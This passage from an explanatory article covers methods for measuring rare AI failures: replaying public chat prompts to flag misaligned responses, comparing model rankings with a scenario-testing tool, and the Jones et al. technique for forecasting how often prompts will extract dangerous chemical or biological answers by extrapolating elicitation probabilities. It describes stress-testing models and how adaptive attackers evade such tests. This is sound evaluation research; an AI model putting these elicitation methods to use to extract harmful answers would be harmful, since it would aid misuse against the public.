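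Public data also let researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned responses. Eleven of those models also appeared in published results from Petri, an Anthropic program that tests models in invented scenarios. The two methods ranked these 11 models in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.97).

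This agreement doesn't show that either ranking predicts failures in use, because the researchers had no records of real use from the other companies. They acknowledge that an OpenAI grader may favour OpenAI's models. Another grader produced nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

OpenAI says its simulation can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would occur 5,000 times a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

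Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast such failures from near misses. Because of random sampling, a prompt that a model almost always refuses may occasionally get a harmful answer. They call the probability of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. A model would pass an ordinary test on two prompts with elicitation probabilities of one in 10,000 and one in a billion. Measuring these probabilities shows which prompt came closer to getting a harmful answer.

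The method estimates how the highest elicitation probability grows as people send more prompts. In the invented example below, a tester has measured the values for 100 and 1,000 prompts and forecasts the other two.

| Number of prompts | Highest probability expected | As a power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10⁻³ |
| 10,000 | 0.56% | 10^−2.25 |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | 10^−1.69 |

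Each exponent is three quarters of the one above it. No prompt in the test had more than a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful answer, but the tester should expect one prompt among 100,000 to have a chance of about 2%.

Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. If ψₙ is the score that one prompt in n exceeds, their forecast assumes a straight line:

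ln(1/n) = a · ψₙ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. In the example, a is about −8.0 and b is about −22.4. For n = 100,000, the left side is −11.5, so ψₙ is about −1.36, which corresponds to a probability of about 2%.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with the highest or lowest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the highest value follows one of three types of distribution, whatever the distribution of the individual values. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for which the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score falls in a straight line when the scores are high enough. They justify this choice by analogy with the steady improvement of language models during training, which is not a proof. In their tests with sampled answers, many but not all of the curves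 were close to straight.

The researchers also forecast the combined risk from all prompts, which can be high even if no single prompt is likely to get a harmful answer.

### How accurate the extrapolation was

The main experiment covered instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological tasks. A separate language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each task, and the researchers calculated the probability that each of four Anthropic models would give one particular harmful answer. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual value.

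In extrapolations from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

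The probability of one exact answer is a poor measure of harm, because a model can give the same instructions in many different words. Jones and colleagues therefore also sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. In some cases, no prompt in the small sample had more than a 50% chance of success, but one in the larger sample did. The forecasts predicted this 75% of the time.

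The "deployments" in these experiments were only larger samples of the same artificial prompts, so the study tests extrapolation to more prompts but not to real users. The method assumes that future prompts resemble the tested ones, but real attackers change their prompts when the model refuses. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 uses a trick that works half the time. A sample of 1,000 has only a 2% chance of including such a prompt, and a line fitted to the other prompts contains no information about it. Each line is also fitted to only ten points, so the forecast depends heavily on which prompts are in the sample.

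Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the real conversations most likely to cause rare failures and then giving them less weight, as a tester can do with snowy photographs. This would make rare failures easier to measure, but only in situations that occur in old conversations. If a new model comes with a new tool, those conversations may not lead to any of the failures the tool makes possible.
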